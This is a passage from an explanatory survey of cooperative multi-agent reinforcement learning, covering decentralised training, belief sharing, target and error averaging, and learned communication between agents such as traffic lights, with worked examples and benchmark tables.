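3. The gradient raises the probability of joint policies that do better than average when the team follows them for k steps and then goes back to drawing at random.

In one example, two agents each hold the number 0 or 1 and see only their own. The team earns 3 per step if both choose 0 and 10 if both choose 1, but loses 5 for each agent that changes its number. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing 0 earns a total of 30 if both start at 0. If both instead switch to 1 for one step and then return, the total is only 18, because the switching penalties cancel the first reward of 10 and returning loses another 10. Staying at 1 for two steps before returning earns 25.2, and staying for three earns 31.7. Averaged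 over the starting states, always choosing 0 earns 24.2 and always choosing 1 earns 95.8. Following the ordinary gradient leaves the agents choosing 0 even if they can switch together, while following the k-step gradient moves them away from that policy when k is at least 3.

In another example, two agents stand on either side of a wall and see each other only when they are close. They can hold down a pair of buttons near the wall for a small reward or a pair at the far ends for a large one. Leaving either pair incurs a penalty. The poor policy is worth 41.7 and the best 152.2. The method needs k = 7 to get past the poor policy, whereas k = 3 is enough for the agent with two indistinguishable states.

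DeWeese and Qu prove that wherever the k-step gradient comes to rest, a joint policy drawn from the learned distribution falls short of the best deterministic one by at most

$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}$$

on average, where g_max is the largest possible reward or cost in a single step. The result covers agents that see only part of the state, including those that see their k-hop neighbourhood on a network (that k is a distance, not a number of steps). Total discounted rewards can differ by at most 2g_max/(1 − γ), so the guaranteed shortfall is 4γ^k of that range. It falls below 10% at k = 36 for γ = 0.9 and at k = 368 for γ = 0.99. The method reaches such a point up to an error that shrinks like 1/T after T updates, if the objective is smooth and the gradients are exact.

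During training, the agents must all draw the same joint policy every k steps. They can do this with a shared list of random numbers, as long as they all know the current distribution. After training, the team draws one deterministic joint policy and keeps it, so the agents no longer need shared randomness.

The size of that distribution is the main obstacle. It has 16 entries in the example with two numbers and 576 in the one with buttons. Three traffic lights that each distinguish 20 queue lengths and choose between two actions have 2^60 deterministic joint policies, or about 10^18, even without memory. Coordinating is now difficult because of the distribution's size rather than the shape of the objective. DeWeese and Qu suggest representing the distribution compactly with diffusion models, neural networks that generate samples from complicated distributions, and leave tests at larger scale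 to future work.

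## How can agents learn together when none of them sees the full state?

The convergence theorems for critic averaging assume that every agent sees the full state. When each agent sees only part of it, the agents can agree perfectly on a critic's parameters and still have no estimate of the team's value.

Suppose there are three traffic lights, each with a reward of minus its queue length, and only the current reward counts (γ = 0). Each light has a critic V(o; ω) = ωq, where q is the number of cars in its observation o. With ω = −1, each critic predicts its own light's reward exactly, so all three lights learn ω = −1, and averaging their parameters changes nothing. If the queues are 8, 4 and 3, the critics output −8, −4 and −3, but none outputs the team's average value of −5.

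The 2018 method avoids this problem because all its critics have the same input. If φ(s) is a list of features of the full state, the part of the average update that contains the rewards is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i} r^i\,\phi(s)=\bar r\,\phi(s)$$

If all agents use the same features of the full state, averaging their critic parameters combines their rewards as a central learner would. If the features describe separate observations instead, each reward r^i multiplies only its own agent's features φ(o^i). The shared critic then learns to predict each agent's reward from that agent's observation, and an actor trained with it behaves much like an independent learner. Varela and colleagues conclude that agents can't obtain the team's value under partial observability by averaging critic parameters. They have to exchange something else, such as estimates of the hidden state, value estimates or total rewards.

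### Sharing beliefs

An agent that knows how its environment works can keep its belief μ, the probability of each state given its history, up to date in two stages. It first predicts the next state from its last belief and action, and then corrects the prediction with its new observation o using Bayes' rule:

$$\eta(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',a)\,\mu_{\text{old}}(s'),\qquad \mu(s)\propto L(o\mid s)\,\eta(s)$$

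Here L(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. A central computer could do the same for a whole team by multiplying the prediction by every agent's L, if the agents' observation errors are independent. Agents that communicate only with neighbours can't do this directly, and reconstructing the exact central belief from their messages is NP-hard in general.

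Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, approximate it with one exchange of beliefs per time step:

1. Each agent i corrects its own prediction with its own observation, giving the observation extra weight β:

$$\psi_i(s)\propto L_i(o^i\mid s)^{\beta}\,\eta_i(s)$$

2. Neighbours exchange these intermediate beliefs, and each agent takes a weighted geometric mean, with the same kind of weights c(i, j) as in a consensus step:

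$$\mu_i(s)\propto\prod_{j}\psi_j(s)^{c(i,j)}$$

3. Each agent acts on its belief μ_i and receives its own reward.
4. Neighbours tell each other their actions. Each agent predicts the next state, averaging over the possible actions of agents that aren't its neighbours.
5. Each agent computes a temporal-difference error with a critic V(μ_i; ω^i) whose input is the belief. It updates the critic and takes an ordinary consensus step on the parameters.

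Averaging the critics makes sense again here because their inputs are now nearly the same.

For example, suppose the three lights want to know whether there is a jam on the road, and at first they consider it as likely as not. A's reading is twice as likely with a jam as without one, B's is four times as likely, and C's reading is uninformative. A central computer would multiply the three ratios and get odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. With β = 3 and Metropolis weights, the lights get the following:

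| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds from own reading | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Odds after the extra weight (cubed) | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Odds after one exchange | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Probability of a jam | 94% | 89% | 80% |

A gives its own reading too much weight, and C has not yet received A's reading. More exchanges would bring all three to odds of 8, because taking a geometric mean is a consensus step on logarithms. The extra weight from β compensates for the averaging. With β = 1, the odds would be only 2, a probability of 67%, even if every pair of lights were linked.

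### Three theorems about shared beliefs

Kayaalp and colleagues' first theorem bounds the gap between an agent's belief and the central one. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs' probabilities, which is zero if the beliefs are identical. In the long run, its expected value for N agents is at most

$$D=\frac{2\sqrt N\,\beta\lambda B+(N-d_{\min})\,\tau}{1-\kappa}$$

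When β = N, λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging weights, which also determines how fast the agents reach consensus. B bounds the logarithm of any observation's probability. d_min is the number of agents in the smallest neighbourhood, counting the agent itself, and τ bounds the error that each extra hop of unknown actions adds to the predictions. κ is close to 0 if the effect of the environment's past states fades quickly and close to 1 if it fades slowly. The bound is zero if every pair of agents is linked, all weights are equal and β = N.

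On sparser networks the bound is loose. For the three lights with B = 1, κ = ½ and no error from unknown actions, D is 13.9. An agent could satisfy this bound while giving the true state a probability of one in a million, even if the central belief were certain of that state.

The second theorem bounds how much the agents' critics can differ. After enough steps, their average distance from the team's mean parameters is at most proportional to the step size times the network factor λ/(1 − λ), apart from smaller terms. This factor is 2 for the three lights and about 3,000 for a line of 100 agents.

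The third theorem compares the mean critic with one that a central computer trains using the central belief and the average reward, while the agents still act on their local beliefs. The distance between the two is at most a constant times

$$2\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

where D is the bound from the first theorem. Neither more training nor smaller steps reduce this term, because it comes from the difference in beliefs. Once D exceeds 0.69, the term is also larger than √2, the greatest possible distance between two lists of probabilities. The theorem then gives no more than one would know without comparing the beliefs at all.

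Both critic theorems assume a linear critic, bounded rewards and regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero with strength ρ. If the belief is used as the feature vector, ρ must exceed γ/√2, or 0.64 for γ = 0.9. Regularisation this strong distorts the values badly. For example, in an environment with a single state and a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 10, but the regularised critic settles at about 0.73.

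In their simulation, Kayaalp and colleagues set ρ to 0.0001, far below what the theorems require at any usual discount factor. Eight fixed sensors tracked a moving target on a 10×10 grid, and their observations grew noisier with distance. Each sensor aimed at the cell it believed most likely to contain the target, earning 1 for a hit and 0.2 for a near miss. The sensors' critics soon agreed closely, and their squared temporal-difference errors were comparable to those of the centrally trained critic. This suggests the method works better than the theorems guarantee, although the results average only three runs.

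The sensors followed a fixed rule throughout because the method only evaluates a policy. It also requires each agent to know its own observation probabilities and a local model of how the state changes. If agents have to derive that model themselves, they need the full transition rule and every agent's policy. Messages also get longer as the number of states grows. With three traffic lights that each distinguish 20 queue lengths, every message would contain 8,000 probabilities. The agents also need the network while they act, as well as while they learn.

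*Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026) removes those messages by giving every agent an identical neural network that estimates its teammates' states. If the agents' observations are similar enough, their estimates will be similar too. However, training the network requires recording the true states beforehand, under policies that have access to the full state.

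### Memory without a model

An agent without a model can't apply Bayes' rule, but it can learn to summarise the past. Policies that use an agent's whole history, like those in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), would need ever more memory, so agents usually compress the history with a recurrent neural network. This network keeps a fixed number of values, called the hidden state, and updates them with each new observation. The actor and critic take the hidden state as input. A popular version, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), learns how much of the old hidden state to keep.

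If light B's hidden state contains the previous count, B can tell whether its queue is shrinking or growing. Training adjusts the network to keep such details when they help predict or earn rewards, so nobody has to specify the possible states or their probabilities.

Kayaalp and colleagues write that recurrent networks can do poorly when the signal in the data is weak, that their hidden states are hard to interpret, and that they have no performance guarantees. Memory also doesn't replace communication during training. B may infer from its past counts that A has been holding traffic back, but it still doesn't receive A's reward.

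### Averaging the targets

The method of Varela and colleagues in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, called DNA-MARL (double networked averaging), needs no model and no beliefs. Agents average the numbers that their critics are supposed to predict, as well as the parameters. The actor-critic version starts all critics with the same parameters and then repeats these steps:

1. The agents act for an episode without communicating. Each records its own observations, actions and rewards.
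2. For every step t of the episode, each agent computes a target y from its own reward r and its critic's estimate for the next observation o′. The parameters ω₋ are a slowly updated copy that keeps the targets stable:

$$y=r+\gamma\,V(o';\omega_-)$$

3. The agents take K consensus steps on these targets, over links that change at random each round. Each agent ends up with an estimate ȳ_t of the team's average target for every step.
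4. Each agent trains its critic to predict ȳ_t from its own observation.
5. Each actor makes an action more likely if ȳ_t was higher than its critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower.
6. Every few episodes, the agents also take K consensus steps on the parameters of their critics and actors. This spreads what each has learned from its own data.

The third step changes what an agent learns. In the earlier example, light A raised its own reward from −8 to −2 by releasing its traffic, but lowered the team's average from −5 to −6. If only the next reward counts, A therefore learns to release its traffic when trained on its own target, and to hold it when trained on the averaged one. A never finds out which cars were stuck on the side street, but the average it receives includes the resulting loss of reward.

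With K = 0, the third step does nothing and each agent learns from its own targets. The experiments with the actor-critic version used K = 5 rounds, with only one working link per round. With three agents, each round halves the expected squared disagreement, so about 3% of it remains after five rounds. With four agents, 13% remains.

Averaging can also dilute information that only one agent has. Suppose the team will receive a reward of −3 in two steps if a large platoon is approaching, which happens half the time, and only A can detect the platoon. Ignoring discounting, A's values should be −3 with a platoon and 0 without. One step before the loss, A's critic correctly gives −3 or 0, but B's and C's give −1.5 either way. The averaged targets for the previous step are therefore −2 and −1, which differ by 1 when they should differ by 3. Each further step of delay divides the difference by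 three again. The difference shrinks more slowly if the target adds up several actual rewards before using the critics' estimates, as the actor-critic agents in the experiments did with 5 or 10 rewards.

Even if the average were perfect, A would still act on its own observation. So the hidden-state example, in which one agent moves another without seeing the other's position, still applies, and a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy.

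### How well does DNA-MARL work?

Varela and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks with private rewards. In the three foraging tasks, agents on a grid see only two squares in each direction. They collect fruit that may be too heavy for one agent, and only those that load a fruit receive a reward. In Spread, each agent tries to reach a landmark without colliding with the others. In Adversary, the learners protect a target. Tag is the pursuit task with three predators. The medium foraging task has four learners, Adversary has two, and the others have three.

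Each score below is the mean over ten random seeds at the best of 41 checkpoints during training. The last column shows the second 2018 algorithm, which averages critics and learns a model of the team's reward.

| Task | Central training | DNA-MARL | Independent learners | Critic averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
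| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.30 | 16.46 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −94.39 | −93.49 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.10 | 19.63 |

*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes consensus-based methods as performing worse than central training, because agreement takes time and the agents learn from an estimated reward. DNA-MARL closed most of that gap on these tasks, but critic averaging scored below independent learning on all three foraging tasks, possibly because the averaged critic doesn't represent the team's value.

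The comparison on the last three tasks isn't entirely fair because DNA-MARL and central training had recurrent networks, while independent learners and critic averaging had networks without memory. The difference of about seven points on Tag therefore mixes the effects of averaging and memory. All four methods had memory in the foraging tasks, so these give cleaner evidence for target averaging, though the gains are smaller. When Varela and colleagues tested components separately, adding target averaging to critic averaging significantly improved results on Tag, which suggests that memory doesn't explain the whole difference.

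The Q-learning version did less well. Its agents average targets that contain the value of their own best next action:

| Task | Central value decomposition | DNA-MARL | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, hard | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Adversary | 9.64 | 12.51 | 13.61 |
| Spread | −94.77 | −93.06 | −92.69 |
| Tag | 23.27 | 15.77 | 15.54 |

Independent learners had higher means on Adversary and Spread, though neither difference was statistically significant. The component tests are stronger evidence against the main idea, because the Q-learning version's gains came from averaging parameters, and averaging the targets made foraging worse. Varela and colleagues suggest that agents may forage best when each walks to the nearest fruit and ignores the others, in which case a team signal only adds noise.

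In the Q-learning tests, Varela and colleagues replaced the method of Chen and colleagues (2022), in which agents average their actors, with the centrally trained algorithm it builds on, because the code for Chen's method was not public. They argue that this is fair because the central version has more information. It scored 0.31 on hard foraging, but unlike the other methods it had no memory there, so the low score is weak evidence about averaging actors.

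Agents of different kinds can average targets, but the sixth step, parameter averaging, doesn't work for them. Agents can average critics only if their observations have the same format, and actors only if their actions do too. In *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), agents share weights only with others within range that have the same goal. Traffic lights at junctions of different shapes would have to skip parameter averaging or do it only within groups. No convergence proof covers DNA-MARL, with or without parameter averaging.

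### Averaging errors instead of targets

In DNA-MARL's Q-learning version, each agent's Q-function has to predict the team's target alone. Suppose A's action adds 0 or 2 to the team's reward and B's adds 0 or 10. To A, B's contribution is then noise five times as large as the effect of A's own choice. A value decomposition network, a centrally trained method, reduces this noise by writing the team's Q-function as a sum:

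$$Q(o,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(o^i,a^i;\omega^i)$$

B's term can now account for B's part of the reward and A's term for A's. The central computer trains all the terms on the same number, the sum of the agents' temporal-difference errors. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) replaces the central computer with messages between neighbouring agents. Each agent computes its own error, averages it with its neighbours' errors in one consensus step, and multiplies the result by the number of agents to estimate the sum.

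One consensus step can leave agents with numbers far from the true sum of their errors. If the three lights have errors of −6, 0 and 3, the sum is −3, so all three should lower their estimates. On the line with Metropolis weights, A gets −12, B gets −3 and C gets 6, so C wrongly raises its estimate. The experiments draw a new connected network for each exchange, so these mistakes vary from one exchange to the next. But with these weights, averaged over all connected networks of three agents, an agent's own error still counts twice as much as each teammate's.

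For agents with the same kinds of observations and actions, a second version adds gradient tracking. Each agent keeps a running estimate z^i of the team's average gradient, and the agents update it together with their parameters:

$$z^i\leftarrow\sum_j c(i,j)\,z^j+g^i_{\text{new}}-g^i_{\text{old}},\qquad \omega^i\leftarrow\sum_j c(i,j)\,\omega^j-\eta z^i$$

Here g^i is the gradient of agent i's own loss and η is the step size. Each agent adds only the change in its gradient, so the mean of the z^i always equals the mean of the latest gradients. The agents then move in similar directions. With plain parameter averaging, each agent first follows its own gradient, and the consensus step then brings their parameters back together.

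The method makes one demand that DNA-MARL doesn't. Every agent must receive the team's reward at each step, so it can't help lights that receive only their own rewards. The agents otherwise see only their own observations, except in four robot tasks, where each robot receives everyone's observations but knows only its own actions. Varela and colleagues ran ten tasks with ten seeds each. Five of them show the range of the results:

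| Task | Independent learners | Averaged errors | With gradient tracking | Central value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Tag | 23.00 | 31.41 | 15.99 | 18.33 |
| Material transport | 12.81 | 18.07 | 17.32 | 21.82 |
| Warehouse | 21.99 | 28.74 | 29.54 | 23.65 |
| Arctic transport | −43.51 | −37.56 | −49.50 | −30.93 |

Varela and colleagues report that averaging errors matched or beat central value decomposition on six of the ten tasks. Gradient tracking beat independent learners on five. On medium foraging, where the agents are interchangeable, it raised the score to 0.72, compared with 0.79 for central training with shared parameters. In Arctic transport, where drones and two kinds of ground robots have different jobs, gradient tracking did worse than no communication.

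The high score on Tag came from a weakness in the prey, which followed a fixed, pretrained policy. Two predators ran away from it, the prey stopped moving, and the third predator bumped into it repeatedly. Varela and colleagues attribute the predators' discovery of this tactic to noisier error estimates, which made their policies more diverse and let them explore more situations. A prey that could learn might soon learn to keep moving.

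### Imagining the teammates' policies

Training a critic that estimates the value of joint actions requires the teammates' next actions. In MADDPG, a widely used centrally trained actor-critic method for continuous actions, the trainer computes these from every agent's policy and observations. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), each agent predicts its teammates' actions itself. Its actor receives only its own observation but outputs an action for every member of the team. The agent takes its own action and uses the others, which are produced by "surrogate policies", to compute its critic's targets.

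An agent trains its surrogates to choose the actions its own critic rates highest, so they predict what would suit the agent rather than what its teammates do. Agents can then fail to coordinate when several joint actions are equally good. In the penalty game, agent 1 might expect the pair (a, a) and agent 2 the pair (c, c). Each plays its own part, so the joint action is (a, c) and the team receives a penalty.

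Bolliger and colleagues tried to prevent such conflicts by letting agents share information about their critics. In the "hard" version, agents replace their critics with weighted averages. In the "soft" version, each agent adds a penalty to its training loss when its critic's parameters differ from its neighbours', so the exchange influences what the agent learns without overwriting it.

Each agent's critic needs that agent's own observations and reward, plus the true joint action. This is less information than central training requires, but more than DNA-MARL does. The main tests used Spread with 2 to 10 agents and a common reward. Each agent observed the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates, so little was hidden except its teammates' velocities. The tests are therefore better evidence about training without a central computer than about partial observability.

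Central MADDPG scored highest with two or three agents. With four or five, the decentralised versions reached about the same score sooner, but the networked versions never outperformed the version with no network. In the main runs, each agent gave its teammates' critics a combined weight of 0.001. When Bolliger and colleagues raised this weight to 0.05, the networked versions learned more slowly, and hard averaging became unstable with three agents and no longer converged with more. Linking ten agents in a ring instead of linking every pair made little difference.

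All the methods learned effective policies only for teams of two or three agents, so similar scores in larger teams may just mean that they failed in similar ways. Adding recurrent networks didn't help, but these agents could already observe almost everything relevant, so memory had little to add.

### Learning from the total return

Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observations*, do without a critic. Their method is zeroth-order, meaning that it estimates the gradient only from how well slightly altered policies perform:

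1. Each agent draws a random direction u^i, with one normally distributed number for each of its policy parameters, and shifts its parameters by a small amount h times u^i.
2. The agents act for an episode using the shifted policies, and each adds up its own discounted rewards.
3. They take a fixed number of consensus steps on these totals, so that each agent i has an estimate Ĵ^i of the team's average return.
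4. Each agent compares this estimate with the one from the previous episode and updates its original parameters:

$$\theta^i\leftarrow\theta^i+\alpha\,\frac{\hat J^{\,i}_{\text{now}}-\hat J^{\,i}_{\text{before}}}{h}\,u^i$$

Every agent moves its policy in the random direction it just tried if the team did better than last time, and in the opposite direction if the team did worse. An agent often moves the wrong way because its teammates changed their policies too, but their random directions are independent of its own, so these errors cancel on average.

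Subtracting the previous return makes the updates much less noisy. Suppose the return is −500 in one episode and −498 in the next, and h is 0.1. The agents then multiply their directions by 20. Without the subtraction, they would multiply them by −4,980, although the return has hardly changed. The subtraction doesn't bias the estimate, because the previous return is independent of the new direction.

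The agents need only their own observations and rewards. They don't need to know the state or one another's actions, and their policies don't need to be similar. Each message they send is a single number, regardless of the size of the team or its neural networks. They don't use a critic, so errors in a critic's estimates of hidden states can't affect their learning.

With few consensus steps, the agents' estimates of the team's return differ, which biases their updates. An optional technique called value tracking reduces this bias. Each agent starts the averaging from its last estimate plus the change in its own return, instead of from its new return. Suppose the lights' returns were −800, −400 and −300 and all three estimates had reached −500. If A's return then improves to −790, the new starting values are −490, −500 and −500. Their mean is still correct, but they differ by at most 10 instead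 of 490.

According to the abstract, the method converges to a neighbourhood of the global optimal policy, but the paper uses a weaker criterion. The gradient of a smoothed objective must be nearly zero. This objective is the expected return after random shifts of the parameters, and a point that meets the criterion can be a poor joint policy. If the return changes by at most L₀ per unit change in the parameters, smoothing alters it by at most hL₀√d, where d is the number of parameters across the team. The size of the neighbourhood also depends on how many consensus steps the agents take in each episode.

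In Zhang and Zavlanos's experiments, their estimator needed fewer samples than others that also test one policy per episode. Its estimates are still noisy, because the agents use a single number to estimate the gradient for every parameter. Suppose the return is a linear function of d equally important parameters and has no other randomness. The variance of the gradient estimate for one parameter is then 2d + 1 times the square of its true value. With 300 parameters in total, the agents would have to average about 600 episodes to make the typical error as small as the gradient itself. With 30,000, a modest number for neural networks, they would need about 60,000.

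## What should agents tell each other while they act?

So far, most messages have helped agents learn. Once training ends, Varela and colleagues' agents act only on their own observations, so when light A releases six cars, light B can't detect them until they reach its own sensor. If A messages B when it releases the cars, B has time to clear its queue before they arrive.

Each traffic light could send every observation if communication were unlimited, instant and noiseless. On a limited channel, either the designers or the agents must choose what to send. The engineers behind Pittsburgh's SURTRAC system decided in advance that each light would send its projected outflow of vehicles. In much recent research, the agents learn what to send, and the researchers assume that every sender works properly and shares the team's goal.

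### How an agent learns what to send

A learned message is a list of numbers that the sender's neural network computes from its observation. The receiver's network takes it as an extra input. Training can then calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's loss L, the error that training reduces. The chain rule carries this signal back to the sender's parameters φ_A:

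$$\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \phi_A}=\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial m_A}\cdot\frac{\partial m_A}{\partial \phi_A}$$

Suppose A releases q cars and sends B the number m = wq, and B then stays green for vm seconds. If q = 6 and each car needs two seconds, the cars need 12 seconds in total, and B's loss is (vm − 12)². With w = 0.5 and v = 1, A sends 3, B stays green for three seconds, and the loss is 81. The derivative of the loss with respect to the message is −18, so a larger message would have reduced the loss. Multiplying by q gives the derivative with respect to w, −108, so A increases w without having been told that its message should represent a number of cars.

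During training, this derivative has to travel from B back to A, so researchers usually train such systems in a simulator. After training, only the messages cross the link.

Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, describe how two methods from 2016 combine incoming messages. In DIAL, the receiver encodes each message and adds the results. In CommNet, it averages the messages before encoding them, which loses information about who sent each one. If agent A reports six cars and agent C reports none, agent B gets an average of three. It would get the same average if the reports were swapped, even though only A's cars are heading for B.

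Later methods use attention, in which the receiver learns how much weight to give each sender. The receiver computes a relevance score for each message and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If A's message scores 2 and C's scores 0, A's gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and C's gets the other 12%. The scores depend on the current observations, so B can give A more weight just after A turns green.

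Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, describe many of these methods as message passing on a graph. In round l, agent i updates its internal vector h_i by

$$h_i^{(l)}=\psi\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \bigoplus_{j\in N(i)}\phi\big(h_i^{(l-1)},h_j^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

Each agent's starting vector encodes its own observation. The function φ builds a message from each neighbour j in N(i), the set of agent i's neighbours. Then ⊕ combines the messages, such as by a sum, an average or attention, and ψ updates i's vector. After one round, B's vector contains information from A and C. After two, C's vector also contains information from A, which B has passed on. In general, L rounds carry information across L links. Unlike consensus steps, these rounds don't have to give the agents the same values, since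 each agent can keep what matters for its own action.

### Traffic lights and vehicle platoons

Chu and colleagues tested learned messages between neighbours on two realistic networked problems. In their method, NeurComm, each agent sends its current state, its latest action probabilities and the hidden state of its recurrent network. Receivers keep these inputs separate instead of adding them up. Neighbours can see from the action probabilities how the agent's policy is changing, which reduces non-stationarity.

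Agents exchange messages once per step, just before acting, so the state of an agent d links away is d − 1 steps old when it arrives.

Training updates are decentralised, but all agents' rewards are available offline. Distant rewards are hard to predict from local information, so Chu and colleagues give them less weight. Agent i maximises the discounted sum over time of

$$\sum_{j}\alpha^{d_{ij}}\,r^j$$

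where d_ij is the number of links between i and j, and α is a spatial discount factor between 0 and 1. With α = 1 every agent pursues the team's reward, and with α = 0 only its own. A value in between makes learning easier but changes the goal. In the earlier example, A gained 6 by releasing its cars and B lost 9, so A would wrongly prefer to release them if α were below 2/3.

The traffic tests simulated an hour of rush-hour traffic on a grid of 25 lights and on a map of Monaco with 28. In the platoon tests, eight vehicles adjusted their speed every tenth of a second to stay 20 metres apart. They had to either close a large gap at the front ("catch-up") or brake together ("slow-down"). The table shows average rewards over 50 test episodes, and values closer to zero are better.

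| Task | NeurComm | CommNet | DIAL | Action probabilities only | No learned messages | Critic averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic grid | −136 | −165 | −214 | −156 | −160 | −188 |
| Monaco | −226 | −263 | −339 | −359 | −370 | −529 |
| Catch-up | −95 | −96 | −246 | −58 | −262 | −420 |
| Slow-down | −935 | −951 | −1,112 | −698 | −2,209 | −1,038 |

NeurComm reduced congestion by 15% on the grid and 39% in Monaco compared with agents that used information from their immediate neighbourhood but had no learned messages. DIAL and CommNet, however, also learn messages and did worse than those agents on the grid. Critic averaging did worst in Monaco, where the traffic lights have different kinds of observations.

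On the platoon tasks, agents that exchanged only their action probabilities did best. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may not help in simple tasks that demand fast reactions. A few crashes can also change these averages a lot, because each vehicle receives a penalty of 1,000 for a single collision.

The best α was 1 for NeurComm on all four tasks, but between 0.8 and 0.9 on three of them for agents without learned messages. This suggests that messages helped agents predict distant rewards. In Monaco, messages also helped the traffic lights exploit a gap in the objective by holding cars back on short entry roads, which kept queues inside the network short but made delays at intersections rise quickly.

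### Which limits do researchers test?

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list the communication limits that researchers have tested or built into eleven methods whose agents communicate while acting:

| Limit | Methods, out of 11 | Largest team among them |
|---|---|---|
| Communication range | 7 | 60 |
| Noisy messages | 2 | 6 |
| Limited bandwidth | 1 | 10 |
| Lost messages | 1 | 6 |

The four methods that ignore range send all messages through a central node, which needs a perfect connection to every agent. The list doesn't include delay. Newer work has begun to fill some of these gaps.

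### Range

Researchers usually model limited communication range by linking only agents within a certain distance of each other, so the network changes as the agents move. Extra rounds of message passing let information travel further.

Shaik tested how many rounds of communication agents need. Each agent encodes its observation and exchanges vectors with its neighbours for K rounds, using attention to combine them. It feeds the result and its own observation to its actor and critic. All agents receive the team's average reward. They average their attention parameters with their neighbours', and training penalises differences between neighbours' final vectors.

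Two of the hardest StarCraft battles, with teams of six and ten, give these win rates:

| Battle | Best centrally trained method | Messages, range 9 | Range 4, one round | Range 4, N/2 rounds | Range 4, N rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | 93.8% | 95.0% | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Ten agents | 91.2% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

Shortening the range lowered the win rate by 11 points in the six-agent battle, even with 40 million training steps instead of 20 million. The shorter range also limited how far agents could see, which may explain some of the loss. Communication rounds beyond N/2 added almost nothing. If ten agents each have five neighbours and exchange vectors of 128 numbers, one round sends 6,400 numbers and ten rounds send 64,000. The ten-agent team gained 2.5 points from using ten rounds instead of one, less than the standard deviation of its one-round result.

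Attention helped most when messages were scarce. With one round of messages, it beat plain averaging in all three battles where Shaik compared them, but with more rounds, averaging did about as well in two of the three.

### Bandwidth

To compare methods that use a channel differently, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, define a common budget β:

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta$$

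Here σ is the share of the team that an agent sends to, k is the number of rounds per step, and d is the number of values in a message. Sending 64 values to everyone in one round uses a budget of 64, as does sending 64 values to half the team in each of two rounds.

In many methods, an agent's policy chooses actions using the same vector that the agent sends, so cutting the message from 64 numbers to 4 also leaves the policy with only 4. SLIM, a method by Canesse and colleagues, gives the policy a full-size encoding of the agent's own observation and compresses only a separate copy for sending. Agents can also store all past messages and use attention to pick out the relevant ones. This helps when, for example, a predator needs to know which squares its teammates have already searched.

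The table shows results at β = 64, averaged over four seeds:

| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, medium: steps to capture | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Traffic junction, easy: success | 31% | 86% | 66% | 85% | 99% |
| Traffic junction, medium: success | 77% | 81% | 71% | 96% | 97% |
| Navigation: reward | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

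As the budget fell from 64 to 1, the other methods generally lost much more performance than SLIM, which lost a little on the traffic junction. TarMAC is the most informative comparison because it also separates messages from the policy. With 20 agents on the navigation task, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. However, TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, which may explain part of SLIM's advantage.

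In SLIM, every agent broadcasts to all the others and a central critic trains them, so it isn't a fully networked method. Its budget also leaves out packet headers, rounding, delay and loss.

In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) try to put more useful information into short messages. Their method, MARC, adds a second training loss, which is the error of a separate network that predicts an agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. The agents learn to send messages that reduce this error. Each message is a list of ten numbers. To shorten it, the sender applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the list as a sum of slow and fast waves, and then drops some of the waves. At 40% compression, the sender transmits six numbers, and the receiver uses them to rebuild an approximation of the original ten.

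Agents still learned at message compression levels from 20% to 80%, though they did worse as compression increased. In a StarCraft battle of two units against 64, MARC with compressed messages clearly beat the same learner without communication. Every message arrived, so the test doesn't show how MARC performs when messages are lost, although Pina and colleagues describe the channel as lossy.

They also report that the extra loss made messages more precise, citing a narrower range of numbers (about −4 to 4 instead of −10 to 10) and a drop in differential entropy, a measure of spread, from about 2.1 to 1.3. This is weak evidence, because halving every number in a message lowers its differential entropy by ln 2, or 0.69, without changing what the receiver can learn from it.

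### Loss

The simplest model of a lossy channel deletes each message independently with a fixed probability, but real losses often come in bursts or depend on distance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) covers all these cases with a variable ι^ji, which is 1 if a message from agent j reaches agent i intact and 0 if not. Its value can depend on the agents' positions or on whether the channel was bad a moment ago.

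During training, the method deletes 20% of messages at random and changes the team's reward to

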